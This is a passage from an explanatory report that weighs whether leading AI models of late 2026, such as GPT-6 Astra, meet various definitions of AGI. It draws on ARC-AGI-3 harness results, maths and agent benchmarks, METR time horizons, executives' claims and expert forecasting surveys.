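Errors that a model doesn't notice are also more serious than an inability to calculate. Most people know that they can't do a five-digit product in their heads, so they use paper or a calculator. Burnell and colleagues include this kind of self-knowledge, which they call metacognition, among their ten faculties. A model that confidently gives a wrong product when it could have used a tool has a weakness in metacognition. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got very long sums wrong, their replies gave no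 sign of the errors. Failing to notice them would not disqualify the models under a standard based on ordinary people, who also miss their own mistakes, but it could under Marcus's standard of human-level reliability.

### Verdicts by definition

The table applies each definition to a leading model of late 2026 with written steps and tools.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
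| Universal intelligence (2007) | High reward across all environments that a computer could simulate | No verdict, because there is no threshold and nobody can calculate the score |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (2019) | Learning new skills about as efficiently as people do | A matter of degree; no, if all the training data counts as practice |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | No, if physical work counts; otherwise it depends on evidence from real jobs |
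| Marcus's definition (2022) | Flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability at a human level | Doubtful, because errors are hard to predict |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay (2023) | Ability to do an open-ended range of tasks without direct training | Yes, and so were the LLMs of 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" (2023) | Breadth, with performance at or somewhat above that of an unskilled person | Yes |
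| Levels of AGI, "Competent" (2023) | The 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, including learning new skills | Uncertain, partly because of the requirement to learn |
| Ten-ability score (2025) | 100 points, including long-term memory storage | No, unless the model can store new memories; GPT-5 scored 57 |
| *Nature* comment (2026) | Breadth and depth comparable to those of individual people | Yes, if autonomy, continued learning and a body are not required |

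## Results on general tests, in real work and in expert surveys

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

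Astra does better than most people on some tests of general ability. There is less evidence from real work, and it is less favourable. Agents now complete long tasks, but they often need a person to intervene, and in one careful study experts rejected the results.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a test of Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning new skills efficiently. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The first two versions used static puzzles. The third consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the rules and the aim, then plan a way to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

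According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes, so trying everything until something works earns a low score.

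When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September in the foundation's standard set-up. In a second set-up, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

### One model, two scores

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that feeds a model inputs and carries out its actions during a test. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes during the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives Astra's scores and the cost of each run at different settings for how much the model reasons.

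| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's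 harness.

Which score is fairer depends on what the comparison is for. A person in the middle of a game remembers why they made their last move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to human conditions in that respect. The Standard harness is more like testing someone with amnesia who can leave themselves notes. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes to rely on. ARC Prize's result suggests that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules very well but is much worse at choosing what it will need to remember. This fits the weakness in memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

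Only the Standard scores are suitable for comparing models, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from that harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison. Astra's Standard score is 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's.

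Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter retains the model's reasoning and gives it no hints about the games.

Astra's efficiency is more surprising than its score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A typical person who finished a level would beat the median about half the time. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need many more actions than people. It now reports that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

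The model's notes give some idea of how it does this. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for the game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and what it was carrying. In a separate trial with a code interpreter, it wrote three programs to find its way through the maze, handle combat and predict the patrols, respectively. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so that trial doesn't compare the model with people.

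If the moves in a game count as practice, Astra learned faster than people did, which is strong evidence in its favour under Chollet's definition. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects and space, so the model's stored knowledge helps it less, but the games may still be less new to a model trained on a lot of text about games.

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. The test's games have fixed rules, a definite end and no randomness, unlike the work of a manager dealing with a late supplier and an angry customer. The hardest part of many jobs is deciding which problem to solve, and ARC-AGI-3 tests that only narrowly, by requiring players to work out what counts as winning.

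### Research mathematics and desktop software

Astra's results elsewhere are uneven. The AGI Society lists the following scores, most of which OpenAI reported itself.

| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer's desktop and programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Longer tasks for agents | 59.3% |
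| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work with typed computer commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automated work | 41.4% |

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of maths problems meant to stay hard for years. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch later corrected errors in the set. A little over a year after the launch, the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

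A few days after Brockman and Huang made their claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. OpenAI says that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and that Astra then translated it into a formal language and verified it. On 10 September the proof had not yet been independently checked. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, many with formal proofs, and warned that results without one could contain errors.

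A program can check every step of a formal proof, so a hidden mistake in the argument is unlikely. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem. Even if they do, the AGI Society is right to separate the two systems, because the discovery would show what the unreleased model can do and only the checking would be evidence about Astra.

Astra's scores are lower on ordinary computer work, which sounds much easier than Navier–Stokes. If a job consisted of five tasks like those in OSWorld, and Astra got each right independently 72.6 per cent of the time, it would get all five right only about one time in five (0.726⁵ ≈ 0.20). These tests are hard, and most people would do far worse than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, so a low score doesn't by itself put a model below human level. But a mathematician who could do research at this level would seldom have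 trouble with office software. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, guessed that the model would be best in areas where its answers can be verified. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers would produce this pattern, because training can reward a correct proof much more easily than a well-handled email.

Newer models have appeared since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Users' preferences give a flatter picture. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous replies, Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points gives a chance of winning a vote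 of

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 26 points means winning about 54 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February, was seventh. Differences that matter a great deal on a research problem hardly affect which reply a user likes better.

Each of these tests can overstate or understate a system's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to people's body language. A test taker can also look less able than it is because it is unfamiliar with the procedure. If OpenAI is right about the settings, Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly an underestimate of this kind. Overestimates are harder to rule out, since a developer that knows which tests will attract attention can train for similar ones.

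### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets a broader standard through a bet made in December 2024. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent.

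The rules allow some tailoring of a system to a task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks, but not ten separate systems. A panel of judges decides the outcome. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The table is an informal reading of how things stood in autumn 2026, over a year before the deadline.

| Task | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
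| Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it accurately | No strong evidence either way |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | No strong evidence either way |
| Write engaging obituaries without made-up facts | No strong evidence either way |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Close: Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3, but with simple games |
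| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a company that sells legal software, but no count of errors |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Unmet as far as Marcus knew; Astra's scores on shorter computing tasks make it doubtful |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No strong evidence either way |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | No strong evidence either way |
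| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Possible if the Navier–Stokes proof holds and people contributed little |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Close: Astra reportedly did this with one proof, but the bet requires 20 out of 20 |

On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That agrees with the forecast quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. But he had no early access to Astra, and the two tasks marked "close" look much more achievable than they did when he made the bet. Most of the others can't be judged yet because nobody has run a proper trial. A film test, for instance, needs a film that no reviewer has written about and a judge who has watched it.

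*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The first objection is a good one, because Marcus and Brundage themselves describe four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of those four, and hardly any individual could do that. Success would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but an AI as capable as most adults could still fail. The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, because the tasks date from 20 months before Astra.

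Several older proposed tests for AGI require a robot, so a chatbot could not take them alone. The AGI Society's list includes Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures how many of the jobs people do for pay a machine can perform. The society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

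### Agents at work

Test problems have clear answers, but real work often has to satisfy someone who knows what they want and can't fully specify it. The best evidence of how agents handle this comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

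Because the papers were unpublished, the agents are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and the judges knew the subject as well as anyone. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. Both models are also older than Astra. The study does show that agents like these can run experiments competently and still fail to produce research that specialists accept.

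OpenAI has reported broadly similar results from its own measurements on its own tasks. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so fewer than half of all tasks in this range succeeded without help, whatever the overall success rate.

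A writer at Epoch AI informally tested AI systems on tasks from the job, without spending much time on improving their performance. Asked to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, Claude Code produced something that worked but had so many factual errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The writer put the chance of success on a first try at 10 per cent by the end of 2026 and 50 per cent by late 2027. This is one person's judgment of a few tasks, but it illustrates a common problem, which is that checking an assistant's mostly correct work can take longer than doing the work yourself.

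METR, the group that investigated OpenAI's agents after the July incident, measures how long a task can get before models fail. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

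where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. At t = h, the chance is one half. With b = 1, chosen for simplicity, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of four hours and 94 per cent of the time on tasks of one hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure for the newest models could be much higher.

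A model's horizon is an average over separate tasks that come with everything the worker needs and can be scored afterwards, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do a job for 16 hours. An employee also learns what colleagues want, remembers last month's decisions and gets better with practice. The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning and long-term planning as abilities that models still lacked in early 2026.

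There is little evidence about most other occupations. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) concludes that this leaves open whether the model meets the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition. For physical work, PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is a single task in a controlled place, and the robot would still get about 40 in every 1,000 parts wrong.

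### Claims by people with something to sell

In the spring of 2026, Brockman called himself "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In September he said that, for him personally, "we're there". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

Huang had declared AGI achieved once before, in March, when a podcast host defined it as an AI that could start and run a company worth a billion dollars. According to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, Huang added that the company would not have to last and that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". He was therefore describing a system that could succeed briefly in business but could not do his own job.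 He gave no definition of AGI in his September statement.

Both companies gain from the claim. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on and is an OpenAI partner. These interests are a reason to give little weight to an announcement without criteria, though they don't make the claim false.

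Walsh is confident that Astra still fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He also thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for the whole. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim because, she argues, nobody can judge whether a model has reached AGI without a stable definition. The same argument applies equally to confident denials that a model has reached AGI.

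Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus told readers Astra looked like a real advance but still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI. He has a stake too, since he has argued for decades that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, and he took Astra's symbolic notes as vindication. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has co-founded a company to develop a different kind of model, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His prediction about the method could be right for bare text predictors and still have little bearing on Astra, which depends on reinforcement learning and the software around it.

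### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's interests, but they rarely ask whether current models are AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because respondents answered before most of the systems described above existed and developers have since done more than scale up those methods.

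The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. An expert who held both median views would see about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

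Much of the gap between these dates and Brockman's comes from the definition. The institute asked about an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could match the average adult at nearly everything and still fail that test because it fell short in one profession. Someone could therefore accept the *Nature* comment's argument that current models are as general as individual people and also expect the institute's version of AGI to take decades.

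The survey also came before Astra. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Those results come from benchmarks, where scores have risen fastest, so forecasters who focus on whole occupations may have reason to move their dates less.
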